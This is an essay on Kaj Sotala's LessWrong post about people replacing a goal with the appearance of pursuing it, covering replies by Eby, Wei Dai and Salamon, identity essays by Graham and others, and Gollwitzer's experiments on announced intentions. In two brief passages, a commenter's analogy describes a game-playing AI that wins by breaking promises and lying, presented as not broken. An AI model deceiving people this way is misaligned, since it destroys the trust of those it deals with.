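# The Curse of Identity: Kaj Sotala on wanting to be someone who does X instead of doing X

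## What Sotala's post argues

The curse of identity is the name that Kaj Sotala, a Finnish student and writer, gave in 2011 to a common way of failing at one's own goals. Take someone who means to become a published author. They talk about the novel, read about the craft, think of themselves as a writer, and year after year do very little writing. On Sotala's account the goal has changed without the person noticing: they set out to write, and what they now work at is seeming like someone who writes. Identity in this sense is a person's conception of themselves. LessWrong's *Identity*, a topic page on the forum where Sotala published the idea, describes it as the set of "I am ___" statements that someone would make. (What makes a person the same person over time is a separate, philosophical question.)

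Sotala's *The curse of identity* was posted on LessWrong on 17 November 2011 and has since received 221 points from readers' votes and 303 comments. LessWrong was then a young forum for people who wanted to reason better, and many of them worried about the Singularity, the prospect of artificial intelligence surpassing its makers. Sotala had come across the idea on Wikipedia in high school, around 2004. By 2011 he thought that such an AI might arrive within his lifetime, that it would eventually take control of humanity's future, and that building one that didn't destroy most of what people value would be very hard. The Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded LessWrong, worked on that problem. Sotala had been a visiting fellow there in 2010.

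The post relies on the idea of signalling, which means acting so as to convince others that one has some quality, whether or not one intends this. A gift to a famous charity helps somebody, but it also shows that the donor is generous, and this can influence the choice of charity even if the donor never thinks about it. Beliefs can also be signals. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, argues that some beliefs work as social signals because they reveal things to people who are trying to read the believer's mind, and that such beliefs are subject to standards besides truth and evidence. Much of this was familiar to LessWrong readers from the economist Robin Hanson, who had blogged about signalling and hypocrisy for years. Sotala complained that most of these readers still underestimated the problem, despite all they had read.

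### Eby's student

Before making his own argument, Sotala quotes PJ Eby, a LessWrong commenter who teaches techniques for changing one's own motivation. Eby was replying to someone who claimed to be studying for better job prospects but could not get the studying done. He suggested that this person perhaps wanted to appear to be the sort of person who would work hard to improve their prospects, without really intending to improve them. That wish is too weak to get anyone through a course, but it is strong enough to sustain a long run of trying and failing, and "presenting yourself with enough suffering at your failure to do it". Feeling wretched about not studying takes less work than earning a degree, and it lets someone go on feeling like a serious student because the suffering serves as proof of seriousness.

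The rest of the post depends on an idea Sotala takes from the quotation, that what looks like weakness of will in pursuing one goal may be competence in pursuing another. Eby called the arrangement a "pretty optimal solution", provided one doesn't think about it, and protested in the comments when a reader took the passage as an accusation of hypocrisy. But Eby's student performs mainly for themselves, while Sotala goes on to write mostly about impressing other people. He moves between the two audiences without saying which matters more.

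### Three cases from his own life

Sotala then describes two failures and one near miss, and invites readers to spot what they share.

When Sotala began university in 2006, he wanted to become capable of useful work on the Singularity, which he believed to be the most important thing facing humanity. He already had trouble with procrastination, so he taught himself to feel guilty whenever he relaxed. He also attempted courses at twice the recommended pace. After a year or two he burned out, and in 2011 he had still not fully recovered. His bachelor's degree took five years, the official target for a bachelor's and a master's together. He later concluded that the goal of spending all his waking time working had replaced his goal of becoming useful. His guilt supports this reading, because he punished himself for resting, which is visible, rather than for failing to learn, which he needed to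 monitor. Still, sincere zeal can also burn out people who have no wish to impress anybody. His ambition survived the burnout. Sotala's *Academic Papers* lists a number of later publications on AI risk, including a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute).

The second case is from politics, where Sotala helped found the Pirate Party of Finland, which campaigns for the free sharing of information and more openness in public decisions. The other members liked his writing, and he got himself elected spokesman. But he hated talking to strangers on the phone, found eye contact distracting, and tended to start a sentence two or three times before it came out right. As spokesman, he had to give reporters a statement ten seconds after their call had woken him up, and respond in live interviews to criticisms that would never have occurred to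 him. He meant to advance the party's cause, but had settled on being its spokesman instead. By his own account, he noticeably damaged the cause before he delegated most of the work and waited for his term to end.

A document from the time fits the story rather well. The party's magazine for members, Piraattipuolue's *Purje 1/2010* (2010), named Sotala pirate of the month for January in recognition of his active work. In the interview he calls himself one of the party's most visible members and says he feels a duty to use that visibility by standing for parliament. He also says the pirate case on copyright is extremely hard to explain in short pieces and needs a whole book, which is strange given that his job was to make ten-second statements. He had evidence of this mismatch but drew no conclusion from it, while the party kept rewarding him for his visibility.

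The near miss happened at the Singularity Institute, where Sotala ended up helping Yudkowsky to write a book. Mostly he sat next to him to make sure that the writing got done, and surfed the web or played a computer game in the meantime. Now and then he offered a suggestion. He couldn't do anything productive of his own alongside, it left him tired the next day, and it bothered him that anyone could have done it. Then Anna Salamon, a colleague there, pointed out that he might be better placed for the task than others exactly because so many people would feel that way and prefer to do something else. Economists would call this his comparative advantage: the work in which he gave up least, compared with other people, by doing it. His stated goal was useful work on the Singularity. The goal creeping in was to write papers, or do something else that few others could. Thanks to Salamon the cost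 came to little more than some discontent, though he could easily have walked away from useful work because it looked like nothing. (Years later a reader commented that they had somehow thought visiting fellows did more.)

This third case is the clearest of the three because he was able to do the job. In the other two, he had taken on too much or had a job he was bad at, and either would explain much of what went wrong. The third job tired him and kept him from his own work, but he attributes his unhappiness to the feeling that anyone could have done it.

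### The argument

Sotala says that in each case, as soon as he set a goal, his brain "automatically and invisibly" turned it into the goal of doing something that gave the impression of prestigious work for the cause.

1. The human mind consists of many parts, or modules, that do different jobs.
2. Some of these parts evolved to make us seem impressive and to gather allies.
3. Those same parts evolved to subvert the ones that hold our conscious beliefs, so they can redirect a conscious goal without our noticing.
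4. So a person who sincerely believes they are working for a goal may be putting their effort into persuading others that they are working for it.

The first premise has a contested history. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban defend modularity as a useful framework and report more than two decades of intense debate about it, some of which they attribute to misunderstanding. Sotala needs only a weak version of the premise, that processes outside a person's awareness can work against the aims the person would state, and few psychologists would deny that.

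Sotala's argument depends more on the third premise, which is close to William von Hippel and Robert Trivers's proposal that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. In *Protesting too much*, a commentary on that proposal, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that it ignores how deceiving others harms the deceiver morally and whether self-deceived talk is credible. They think some of this talk is better understood as a signal to oneself. That would fit Eby's student better than it fits Sotala's premises. The third premise is a serious hypothesis, but Sotala treats it as settled.

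Sotala's premises also don't fit his cases well. Parts of the mind that evolved to impress people ought to be reasonably good at it, but a burned-out student and a fumbling spokesman aren't very impressive. Sotala added in the comments that by prestige he meant whatever the person themselves considers prestigious. This hardly solves the problem, since he also failed to graduate quickly, which he cared about a good deal. Readers raised the problem at once, and within weeks Sotala had changed his explanation of the cause. Even if his first explanation was wrong, people may well swap the goal of doing something for the goal of seeming to do it.

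Strictly, Sotala's premises show only that the swap may happen. How often it happens is an empirical question, and the post's evidence is three episodes from his own memory, chosen because they fit, and a long list of examples.

### The wider examples

The examples in the list vary in how well they fit the premises. In a good fit, a person has a sincere goal, an easier activity gives the impression of pursuing it, and the effort stops at about the point where that impression is secure.

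Would-be authors fit this pattern, since Sotala says they want to be writers but don't want to write. So do students who look hard at work but learn little. People who use self-help often try a technique, find that it helps, and drop it, which is odd if they want the result but sensible if trying techniques is itself the reward. Failing lets them buy the next book and remain people who are working on themselves. Sotala also includes people who report that reading LessWrong helps them with procrastination but have no objective measure of it, and people who write posts like his instead of solving their problems.

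Laziness is the obvious alternative explanation for this whole group. One commenter pointed out that a person can care about a cause but care more about being lazy. Another replied that such a person would spend their few energetic hours finding the best charity, set up as large a monthly donation as their laziness allowed, and then go back to being lazy, while someone who wants to appear caring would behave quite differently. This is a good test, but Sotala doesn't apply it to the authors or the students in the post.

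Unglamorous charity work shows the same pattern as the third autobiographical case, on a larger scale. Charities struggle to find people for dull but badly needed work, and even people who believe they care about the cause find such work hard to do. Many of the same people will work hard at more visible jobs, so prestige explains the difficulty better than laziness does.

Chosen ignorance fits Sotala's account less well. People avoid learning how their actions hurt others, or which charities do the most good, and Sotala suggests that this protects their claim to be good people, because nobody can blame them for what they didn't know. He adds that researchers on artificial general intelligence may avoid thinking about its risks. This is plausible, but often there was no earlier, sincere goal for the concern with appearance to displace. A researcher may never have set out to reduce the risks,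 and also has a salary and a career as reasons not to think about them. The same objection applies to people who do a good deed and then feel entitled to some selfishness, which psychologists call moral licensing and have tested in experiments. Sotala interprets it as managing an altruistic image, which is one of several possible interpretations.

Whether the curse of identity applies to contrarians depends on the person. Sceptics who pride themselves on debunking pseudoscience may start to attack anything that resembles it, whatever its merits, and intellectuals may question accepted wisdom because questioning sets them apart. If they began by wanting the truth, they are pure examples of the curse. But it is hard for others to tell a contrarian who is posing from one who is honestly mistaken.

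The "freelancer's curse", Sotala's name for the difficulty of working full days at home, is the example that fits his argument least well. His premises do imply that people will work less hard when no colleagues can see them. But Kristine Kathryn Rusch, the writer he quotes on the subject, describes mistaking boredom for hunger whenever the work gets difficult, and going to get food at home wouldn't impress anyone.

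### Humble work and the size of the problem

Sotala ends by warning that someone who notices their own weakness for prestigious work may resolve to take the least prestigious job available, to prove they are the kind of person who doesn't care about prestige. They would still be choosing based on the story they can tell themselves and others, when they should choose based on marginal impact, the difference their doing the job makes. Helping with Yudkowsky's book could itself have been a choice based on such a story, and one commenter observed that Sotala could now brag of having done important work that nobody else wanted.

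The warning is sound, and it makes the theory harder to test. If the same motive can lead to both glamorous work and drudgery, we can't infer a person's motive from their choice of job. We would need other evidence, such as whether they ever compared the options by their results, or what they do once somebody points out the pattern. Sotala gave an example of the latter in the comments. He had been struggling to study a lot of mathematics because reading Yudkowsky had led him to see it as the most prestigious field. When he noticed this, he felt relieved and took easier courses so that he could finish his master's degree. He also admitted to refreshing the page to see whether the post had gained more votes.

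Early in *The curse of identity*, Sotala says he has become convinced that problems of this kind are the number one problem humanity has. He offers no evidence for the ranking and doesn't compare these problems with war, poverty or AI risk, which he had put first in 2006. The curse could make every other problem worse by wasting effort that people put into solving it, but supporting the ranking would still require some idea of how much effort is wasted, which Sotala doesn't give.

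A commenter called muflax doubted that there was a problem, and compared people to an AI that wins at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, by breaking its promises. The part of the AI that talks to the other players has no access to the plan, so it lies more convincingly. Nobody would call that AI broken, muflax argued, so there is no reason to call people broken if they want status and have an efficient way of getting it. Sotala partly conceded the point, writing that he had mixed different situations together. A person who finds out that they like prestigious charity work for the prestige, and goes on liking it, has no problem as such. The student is worse off because part of them isn't aiming at the degree, so they have to spend far more time and energy on it than someone whose motives all point the same way.

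## Why the goal gets replaced: signalling, self-image or poor heuristics

Sotala's first explanation is that parts of the mind built for impressing people take over a person's goals. He and his readers discussed at least four explanations, including this one, between November 2011 and January 2012. The explanations differ on what the person wants when their effort stops serving the original goal.

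- Seeking admiration: the person picks an activity because it makes other people think well of them, and would pick another if that impressed people more. They needn't know this about themselves.
- Protecting a self-image: the person picks an activity because it lets them go on believing that they are a certain kind of person. Nobody else has to be watching.
- Misjudging what earns admiration: the person is after other people's admiration but has a wrong idea of what people admire, and so may end up with neither the admiration nor the result.
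- Following associations: the person wants the result, but does the things that people usually connect with pursuing it, without working out whether they would help.

What might help depends on why the goal was replaced. Someone who wants admiration has little reason to change course on hearing that their work is useless, but someone who never asked whether it was useful might change at once.

### Admiration and self-image

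The best evidence for the admiration explanation is the kind of work that people turn down. One commenter on *The curse of identity* had entered college planning to become a doctor and join Doctors Without Borders, but gave up because biology was not a strong suit. A well-paid technical job, with part of the pay going to charity, would have done more good, the commenter later decided. This person now tells people who want a do-gooding career to become lawyers and donate, and they never like the advice. If they had merely failed to think of it, some of them ought to be pleased, so it looks as though a career that others recognise as good was part of what they wanted. (They may also just not want to be lawyers, and another commenter replied that law had become a terrible way to get rich.)

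Wanting admiration doesn't by itself replace the original goal. The LessWrong post *not all signalling status behaviors are bad* gives the example of wanting to look good, which gets people to exercise and makes them healthier, but in the extreme case of anorexia ruins their health. Sotala wrote that he could never get a major project done unless it offered some status. On this explanation, the harm comes when a person does what is impressive instead of what is useful.

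The desire for admiration is a weaker explanation for what people do alone. Eby's student, miserable over an unread textbook, impresses nobody but gets to feel like a serious student. One of Sotala's readers described wanting to be a writer because they wanted to be the sort of person who was passionate about something. Writing seemed a good outlet because they were fairly good at it, and they took quite a while to notice that it felt like a chore.

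Another commenter cited an experiment in which people who were assigned environmentally friendly products later acted more selfishly than people who received other products. The commenter concluded that such behaviour isn't about how one looks to others. The experiment supports this less than it seems to, because people have little reason to feel proud of a product they didn't choose, just as they earn little credit for it from others.

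Sotala clarified that he meant prestige in the person's own eyes, which moved him towards the self-image explanation. He wondered whether he should have stressed this more, since everyone was discussing status in the eyes of others. But prestige in a person's own eyes can mean two things. The person may admire people who work long hours, in which case the motive is self-image. Or they may only believe that others admire long hours, in which case they still want others' admiration and may be wrong about how to get it.

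### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, argued for the second reading in the first comment on the post, saying that a large part of the problem is that brains pursue prestige incorrectly. Besides the late degree and the harm to the party, Wei Dai pointed to the book. Helping Yudkowsky with it would at least have earned Sotala an acknowledgement, yet Sotala felt the job was beneath him. So someone who was good at seeking prestige would have chosen differently in all three cases.

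One commenter doubted this, suggesting that people might admire Sotala's devotion to his causes more than they hold the late degree against him, and think less of him for sitting beside an author than they would admit. Another replied that they really were more impressed by people who graduate quickly, and that the first commenter was probably confusing the status Sotala had lost at university with the status he had just gained by writing about it so candidly. The reply seems right, at least for the first two cases, because Sotala couldn't have been working for the approval that his confession would win years later.

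Sotala accepted the objection. In a later comment, he wrote that the core problem in his own case was his "cached and incorrect thoughts" (ideas he had picked up and never examined) about what would lead to prestige, rather than the search for prestige itself. If he had stopped to think, he would have seen that the course load and the spokesman's job would end in failure, but he went with the first cliché of prestige that came to mind.

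This concession keeps admiration as the motive and puts the fault in a belief. But Sotala added that he pushed his doubts away because he unconsciously believed this was his only way to get prestige. That doesn't sound like a simple mistake, because people don't usually resist correction when they have, say, the wrong time for a train.

Another comment may explain why someone who wants admiration can be so bad at getting it. The commenter wrote that such motives range from short-sighted attempts to preserve one's self-image to long-term planning for recognition and power, and would rather have Napoleon as an ally than a drug addict with a ten-minute time horizon. Someone at the short-sighted end might sign up for twice the normal number of courses because it feels good today, without considering how failing them will look. At that end, seeking admiration is hard to distinguish from protecting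 one's self-image.

### Salamon's urges and goals

Anna Salamon, who had changed Sotala's mind about the book, replied to his post on LessWrong on 24 January 2012, with Yudkowsky's help in revising the reply. She thought Sotala and the forum in general were too quick to blame status.

Her example is Joe, who studies long hours and prides himself on his drive to make something of himself. But while studying, he doodles, looks out of the window, or drags his eyes over the page. He also hasn't read a link someone sent him about which degrees lead to the highest earnings. Does this mean Joe doesn't really care about making something of himself?

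Salamon thinks not, and draws on a distinction LessWrong readers already made between what people profess to believe and what they expect to happen. Someone may sincerely say that they are good at chess and still take care to avoid strong opponents. She argues that wanting divides similarly into urges and goals. An urge is a concrete emotional pull, such as wanting the cup of hot cocoa on the table or not wanting to be embarrassed by an empty list of accomplishments. A goal is what we tell ourselves we are aiming at when we deliberate and plan, such as exercising three times a week. Urges are hard to reshape but also hard to get badly wrong, while goals are flexible and can become disconnected from both what we do and any good result.

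Some cases of goal replacement involve other people. Salamon imagines a woman called Sheila who insists that she wants a job but isn't trying very hard to get one. Sheila is living on loans from her friends, which gives her an obvious reason to profess the goal strongly. Goals can also be replaced without an audience. Writing "thank-you notes for wedding gifts" on a to-do list made Salamon feel that she had dealt with the matter. Yudkowsky added that an entry on his own list about sending Salamon and her husband their wedding gift had been very effective at appeasing the need to send one.

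Her main argument starts from the observation that people are as bad at researching hospitals for themselves as for their parents. If poor research for their parents showed that they didn't care about them, poor research for themselves would show that they didn't care about staying alive. But they would run from a tiger, and might well fight one to protect their parents, so they do care about both. They act differently because a tiger triggers an urge much more reliably than statistics on surgical outcomes do.

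This argument works as an answer to the charge of insincerity. Salamon relies on common observation and gives no figures on how people choose hospitals, but few readers will find what she describes surprising. The argument also applies to Sotala, who, as she points out, didn't gain much prestige from feeling guilty whenever he relaxed. She thinks people do want status, and that they understate this as thoroughly as the Victorians understated sex. But she claims that the weak connection between goals and urges is a separate and even bigger problem.

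The hospital example explains less well why Sotala was so busy. People who don't look into hospitals are neglecting something, but he took on a double load of courses and then a public office. Salamon explains this by association. She says our brains sometimes reward us for things that seem roughly associated with a goal, whether or not they bring it about. But she doesn't say which of these things the brain will pick, and in Sotala's case they were mostly impressive ones.

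A reader objected that she had exaggerated the gap. People do get through medical school and control their weight, and if goals affected behaviour so little, they would be useful for little besides signalling. The reader thought it more likely that people have limited willpower and spend it on the goals that matter most. Another commenter suggested that people carry out long plans because others' approval rewards the separate steps. People learn to wear seat belts partly because their parents and friends approve. They keep buying dark cars because nobody thinks worse of them for it, although by the commenter's rough estimate a light car cuts the risk of dying on the road by about a fifth. If that is right, people often act on a goal only because they want approval, and removing that wish could leave them with good intentions but no urge to act on them.

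### An easier question

Four days after Salamon's reply, Sotala published a revision of his own. It relies on an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that he calls the substitution principle. When the fast, automatic part of our thinking can't quickly answer a hard question, it answers an easier, related one, and we don't notice the switch. If you ask people how happy they are with their lives these days, they tend to tell you what mood they are in. If you ask which careers make the most money, they name the ones they associate with wealth.

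Sotala thought that he had done the same with his goals. "How could I advance X" is a hard question, so his mind had answered an easier one, about what behaviour people commonly associate with advancing X. The answers were that dedicated students work all the time, political parties have spokesmen and researchers write papers. None of these was a stupid first guess. They were also the prestigious ones, perhaps because prestige often goes with achieving a lot.

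Sotala wrote that Salamon was correct and that a signalling explanation may not be necessary, but that concerns about status probably still drove his behaviour, perhaps by getting too much weight when the mind picks its easier question. Many of the examples in *The curse of identity* also still seemed to him hard to explain without signalling. By the end of January 2012, he had gone from one cause to two, without settling how to divide the explanation between them.

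One reader called the principle a fake explanation, because any answer a brain produces will correlate with something, and one can always say afterwards that the brain was answering a question about that thing. One defender said that Kahneman's experiments control which easier question is already on a person's mind, and then check whether its answer turns up in reply to the harder one. Another pointed out that the principle is narrower than "people use rules of thumb", because it requires a correct answer to some simpler question. These are good defences of Kahneman, but they help Sotala less, since he worked out which question he had answered only after he knew what he had done.

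The heuristic explanation also fits the timescale poorly, because Kahneman's examples are judgements that people make in seconds, while Sotala overworked for a year or two before he burned out. A bad first guess explains why he started, but hardly why he kept going once the guess was visibly failing. He says that he pushed his doubts away, which would explain why he didn't return to the hard question. The most plausible version of his story therefore combines two of the explanations. He chose the activity by association, and then avoided reconsidering it because he wanted to be admired, or to go on admiring himself.

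### Has anything gone wrong?

These explanations assume that there is a fault to explain. The commenter muflax, who had compared people to a board-game AI that lies well because it doesn't know its own plans, thought there was none. Objectors in the thread strictly applied the economic idea of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. One of them wrote that an agent is its behaviour, so it makes no sense to say that an algorithm does A but wants B.

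One person said they would gladly take a pill that made them pursue their large goals in earnest. Someone replied that this person already had such a pill, because they could just do what they wanted. Someone else thought that people would take the pill once, but that self-help is a pill they have to take every day, and those whose hidden aims it threatens mysteriously start forgetting to take it.

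Sotala's side had three replies. The first, made in a comment, was "I identify with my conscious modules", which often lose out to the unconscious ones. On this view, saying that people want whatever they do as a whole is like saying that a paraplegic could walk if he wanted to. The second reply was that the conflict hurts, and Sotala mentioned the frustration of people who keep stressing over studies that don't progress. The third was that people who notice what they are doing sometimes stop.

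The reply about stopping is the best of them. A person who wanted only status, and was getting it efficiently, would have no reason to give it up on finding out. The other replies are weaker because suffering can be useful to the performance, as Eby had said of his student, and because which part of oneself to identify with is a choice. A sceptic in the thread asked why anyone should side with the part that laments rather than the part that is bored. Sotala's later post *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* treats the mind as a collection of parts with different goals and no clear hierarchy. It defines someone as roughly coherent if they switch to a better strategy for their goals when they become aware of one. A person who switches after noticing must already have had the goal in some form.

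Both sides also used the economist Bryan Caplan's distinction between constraints and preferences. A constraint limits what a person can do, and a preference determines which of the available options they choose. Sotala said that the contented charity worker has a preference, while the student who can't study is under a constraint. The sceptic disagreed and argued that the student dislikes studying, perhaps for good reasons, and exaggerates the pain.

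A reader of Salamon's reply remarked that with a gun to their head they would have to study, and would probably be very productive. A paraplegic at gunpoint still couldn't walk, so by this test the comparison with paralysis fails, and muflax's side is right that the student could study. But that side is wrong to think this settles what the student wants, because the gun works by producing fear, which is an urge, and the student can't produce an urge that strong by deciding to.

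Neither of Caplan's terms fits Sotala's first two cases well. He was able to work and did, but on the wrong things. What a choice reveals about someone's preferences depends on what they believe. Someone who drinks petrol thinking it is gin doesn't reveal a taste for petrol. If Sotala took the spokesman's job because he had never asked whether it would help the party, we can infer little from his choice about how much he cared for the party.

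### One student, four explanations

A hypothetical student wants to do useful research on preventing epidemics. She spends her evenings building an elaborate mathematical model, although tidying up hospital records would help far more. Changing one detail of this example at a time shows where the explanations differ.

| Why she builds the model | If nobody will ever know who did the work | If she learns what researchers really admire | If she learns that the records would help more |
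|---|---|---|---|
| She wants admiration, and the model earns it | She drops it for something visible | No change, since she was right | She keeps the model, unless usefulness impresses her colleagues |
| She is protecting her image of herself as a serious researcher | She carries on | Little change, unless her self-image depends on their opinion | She switches, or finds fault with the news |
| She wants admiration, but the model doesn't earn it | She drops it for something visible | She switches to whatever does earn it | She keeps the model, unless usefulness impresses her colleagues |
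| She does what she associates with research | She carries on | Little change | She switches |

Having the student work in secret shows whether she needs an audience. Telling her what would be more useful is the best test of the association explanation, although Salamon's version makes a weaker prediction than Sotala's. In Sotala's version, she had answered the wrong question, so hearing the right answer should be enough to make her switch. In Salamon's, she may agree entirely and still open the model every evening, because agreeing doesn't give her an urge to tidy records. The self-image explanation is the hardest to test because she could either switch or argue, but it does predict that the news will hurt.

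Two episodes from Sotala's life resemble the last column. His relief at giving up prestigious mathematics for easier courses looks like the relief of someone who had been answering the wrong question. But a commenter asked whether he had merely moved to a smaller community where he would have higher status. Sotala admitted that some of his new plans, if they succeeded, would bring him high status in a different community.

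In the other episode, Salamon's remark about his comparative advantage led Sotala to see the value of his job on Yudkowsky's book. This too looks like a response to learning that the work was useful, but she had also told him that few others would do it, and he had been missing work that few others could do. His response would have separated the two motives only if she had told him that anyone could do the job and that it still needed doing.

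## When an identity hinders action and when it helps

Sotala wrote about how identities can hinder action. LessWrong readers already knew an older warning about how identities affect opinions. In *Keep Your Identity Small*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2009) asks why online discussions of religion and politics are so useless. He concludes that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. A lack of definite answers doesn't explain the problem, he says, because people argue just as badly about what a government policy will cost, which has a definite answer. The topic matters less than who is discussing it. A Bronze Age battle is a safe subject because nobody would know which side to be on, while programmers who identify with a programming language can fight a religious war over it. Graham writes that "the more labels you have for yourself,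 the dumber they make you," and advises letting as little as possible into one's identity.

### Beliefs and actions

Graham's claim is about what people believe, while Sotala's is about what they do, and either can be true of someone without the other. For example, a programmer might identify so strongly with one language that she can't see the merits of any other. If all her employer's code is in that language anyway, her bias doesn't affect her work, and she writes the same programs an open-minded colleague would.

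Ben Landau-Taylor, in *Use Your Identity Carefully* (2013), gives a case of the opposite kind. He thought of himself as someone who didn't wear jeans or T-shirts. He knew perfectly well that jeans were fine in casual settings, where other people wore them, but he couldn't bring himself to act on this. Eventually he decided that it was silly and made a point of wearing jeans to a social event. (This isn't quite the curse of identity, since he had no goal that the appearance of pursuing it could replace.)

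The two claims overlap a little, because a person under the curse is wrong about at least one thing, what they are working for. But the claims lead to different advice. In a footnote, Graham exempts "scientist" from his warning. The label commits a person only to following the evidence, so he compares it to a sign in a cupboard saying to keep the cupboard empty. A comment by orthonormal on Hazard (2019), *The Actionable Version of "Keep Your Identity Small"*, gives this some support. Orthonormal recalls that an identity as someone who handles evidence honestly helped them leave a religion. On Sotala's account, though, "scientist" is as risky as any other label and perhaps riskier than most, because people admire scientists and there are many ways to seem like one without finding anything out.

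In April 2013 a LessWrong contributor drew on both essays and added three harms. One is that people hold on to traits merely because they already have them. For example, Alice is a new student who loves literature and finds business dull. Studying English would give her 2 units of happiness, all from passion, while business would give her 1, all from money. But Alice adapts easily, and if she immersed herself in business she would probably come to love it as much, raising its value to 3. She refuses because it would feel like a betrayal of who she is. The calculation depends on tastes being very easy to change, and the contributor concedes that if Alice really cares most about staying as she is, nobody can prove her wrong.

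An identity can also isolate someone. For example, a man at a nightclub won't dance because he sees himself as dignified, so he stands by the wall and nobody talks to him. Looking silly is bad mainly because it puts people off, and his refusal to dance puts them off more than dancing would. This is close to Sotala's pattern, since the man keeps up an impression in a way that defeats its purpose.

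The third harm comes from tying work to self-worth. If you believe an exam decides whether you are clever, studying for it is frightening, and a bad mark is a reason to give up. PJ Eby, whose remarks about the student open Sotala's post, replied that he had since given self-image a larger place in his theory of motivation. When he first wrote about the subject, nearly every motive he could have named in himself involved self-image. He observed that people who use themselves as the main test subject can't spot a bias that runs through everything they do. The same limitation applies to Sotala's three cases.

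### Identities that get things done

Landau-Taylor thinks Graham is about 90% right. In his view, beliefs should follow the evidence without constraint, but people have good reason to constrain their actions because they so often fail to do what they have decided to do. He considers identity one of the best tools for this. He spent months cultivating an identity as a person who makes events happen, and now, when he notices himself wishing people were doing something, he starts organizing a group to do it. He credits this habit with a tree-climbing expedition and a large meetup in Boston. He also compares identity to a bandsaw and advises people to think very carefully before adding to theirs.

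His habit turns an intention into an urge that arrives when he could act on it, which Salamon thought goals usually fail to do.

Maxwell Peterson gives two more examples in a comment on *The present perfect tense is ruining your life* (PatrickDFarley, 2025). The post distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting to have done it, as with people who would like to have read *Paradise Lost* but don't want to read it. It recommends being honest about which one you want. Someone who is after gold should say "I want to find three pieces of gold", not "I want to work in the mines". Peterson had thought this way for several years and had come to suspect that one can take it too far. While training as an amateur boxer, Peterson would get through the worst of a sprint by yelling "this is easy for me because I'm a fighter!" Thinking that the running was horrible but worth it would have motivated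 Peterson much less. Not being "a person who cheats" also makes it easy for Peterson to be faithful, and Peterson wouldn't feel safe replacing that rule with a calculation.

PatrickDFarley replied that these examples did seem to support motivation by identity. Perhaps such sentences are neither true nor false when a person says them, and work more like self-fulfilling prophecies. He was still unsure where to use them, because people could make themselves miserable pursuing an arbitrary identity, or could give up what may be the most powerful motivation there is.

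The examples suggest a partial answer. An identity is more likely to help when a person can keep it only by doing what it describes. Peterson can remain someone who doesn't cheat only by not cheating. Someone who yells that they are a fighter and then stops running has shown that they aren't one. A would-be novelist, however, can keep the identity for years just by talking.

For an identity to help, the action it requires also has to be the right one. Sotala could keep his identity as a tireless student only by working all the time, but he needed to learn. Landau-Taylor's identity similarly leads him to organise events whether or not they are worth holding.

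This conflicts somewhat with Graham's advice. One LessWrong commenter preferred "I keep fit" to "I am a cyclist", because a cyclist has more trouble accepting a study that favours another form of exercise. That seems right about beliefs, but a vague identity is easier to satisfy without doing much. More things can pass for keeping fit, including buying running shoes, whereas it is hard to overlook that a cyclist never cycles.

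### Experiments on being noticed

Psychologists can test whether people do less for a goal once they seem to be pursuing it. In the 1920s and 1930s, students of the psychologist Kurt Lewin did some of the groundwork by studying what happens when people replace one task with another. Someone who sets out to solve addition problems may come to see the aim as showing mathematical skill, which subtraction problems would show equally well. Lewin's students found that a substitute task gave people the sense of having reached the broader aim if someone else had witnessed it.

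Wicklund and Gollwitzer (1981), in *Symbolic Self-Completion, Attempted Influence, and Self-Deprecation*, built on this with a theory that people come to see themselves as musicians, athletes and so on through symbols that others recognise as signs of progress, such as a prestigious job or a long education. When an important symbol is missing, they seek another. The spokesman's job and the double load of courses both look like such symbols, so this theory, unlike Salamon's, offers a reason why Sotala's misplaced efforts went mostly into impressive things.

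People don't seem to pursue an identity only to be admired. In *Admission of Failure and Symbolic Self-Completion* (1982), Gollwitzer, Wicklund and Hilton studied people committed to identities such as journalist or guitarist. Men with less education in their chosen field were less willing to say anything negative about their abilities, even when they had heard that an attractive woman preferred self-deprecating men. If they had mainly wanted to impress her, they would have been more self-deprecating.

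*When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) is the closest test of Sotala's pattern. It examined whether an intention alone can serve as a symbol of an identity once someone else has noticed it. If so, a law student who tells others about a plan to read law journals will feel a bit more like a lawyer and have less need to read them. This prediction contradicts the usual view that announcing a plan helps people follow through because they want to be consistent and feel answerable to their audience.

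In the first of four experiments, 49 psychology students at a German university wrote down their two most important study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read them through or said that the page didn't belong in the questionnaire and would go in the bin. A week later, the students whose intentions had gone unread reported acting on them on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 for the others. Because these figures were self-reported, the second experiment measured behaviour directly. Law students had 45 minutes to work on practice cases in criminal law, plus time to finish the case they were on. All 30 students in the analysis had said that they intended to make the best possible use of educational opportunities. Those whose answer the experimenter had looked at stopped after 41.5 minutes on average, and the rest after 45.7.

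The third experiment tested who is affected. Sixty-three psychology students said how firmly they intended to study recorded therapy sessions, and could then watch one for up to 40 minutes. Among those who wanted to become clinical psychologists, the ones whose intention had been noticed watched for 29.5 minutes and the others for 34.2. Students with other plans watched for about the same time whether or not their intention had been noticed. Among the aspiring clinicians who said they would probably or certainly move to another university for their training, those whose intention had been noticed watched for 28 minutes and the others for 39. The difference among the less committed aspiring clinicians was 13 seconds.

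This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The 11-minute gap comes from a comparison of about 13 students. The difference among all the aspiring clinicians is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which doesn't check for an effect in the opposite direction.

The last experiment tested the proposed reason for the effect. Twenty-four law students each wrote down three career intentions, then either shared them with a small group or rated pictures of landscapes. They then marked how much they felt like a jurist at that moment on a line below five increasingly large photographs of the same German supreme court judge. Those who had shared their intentions placed themselves higher, at 4.2 against 3.1. But they had also just been talking and hearing about legal careers while the others looked at landscapes, which alone might have made them feel more like jurists.

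There seems to be no direct replication of these experiments. Glessmer (2025), in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?*, looked for later research and found related studies but no clear answer. One of these, Lalot and colleagues (2019), found that people who saw themselves as green generally had stronger intentions to act green. The link disappeared among people who had already done a lot for the environment and had learned that a majority shared their values. This resembles moral licensing, but the study measured only what people intended to do.

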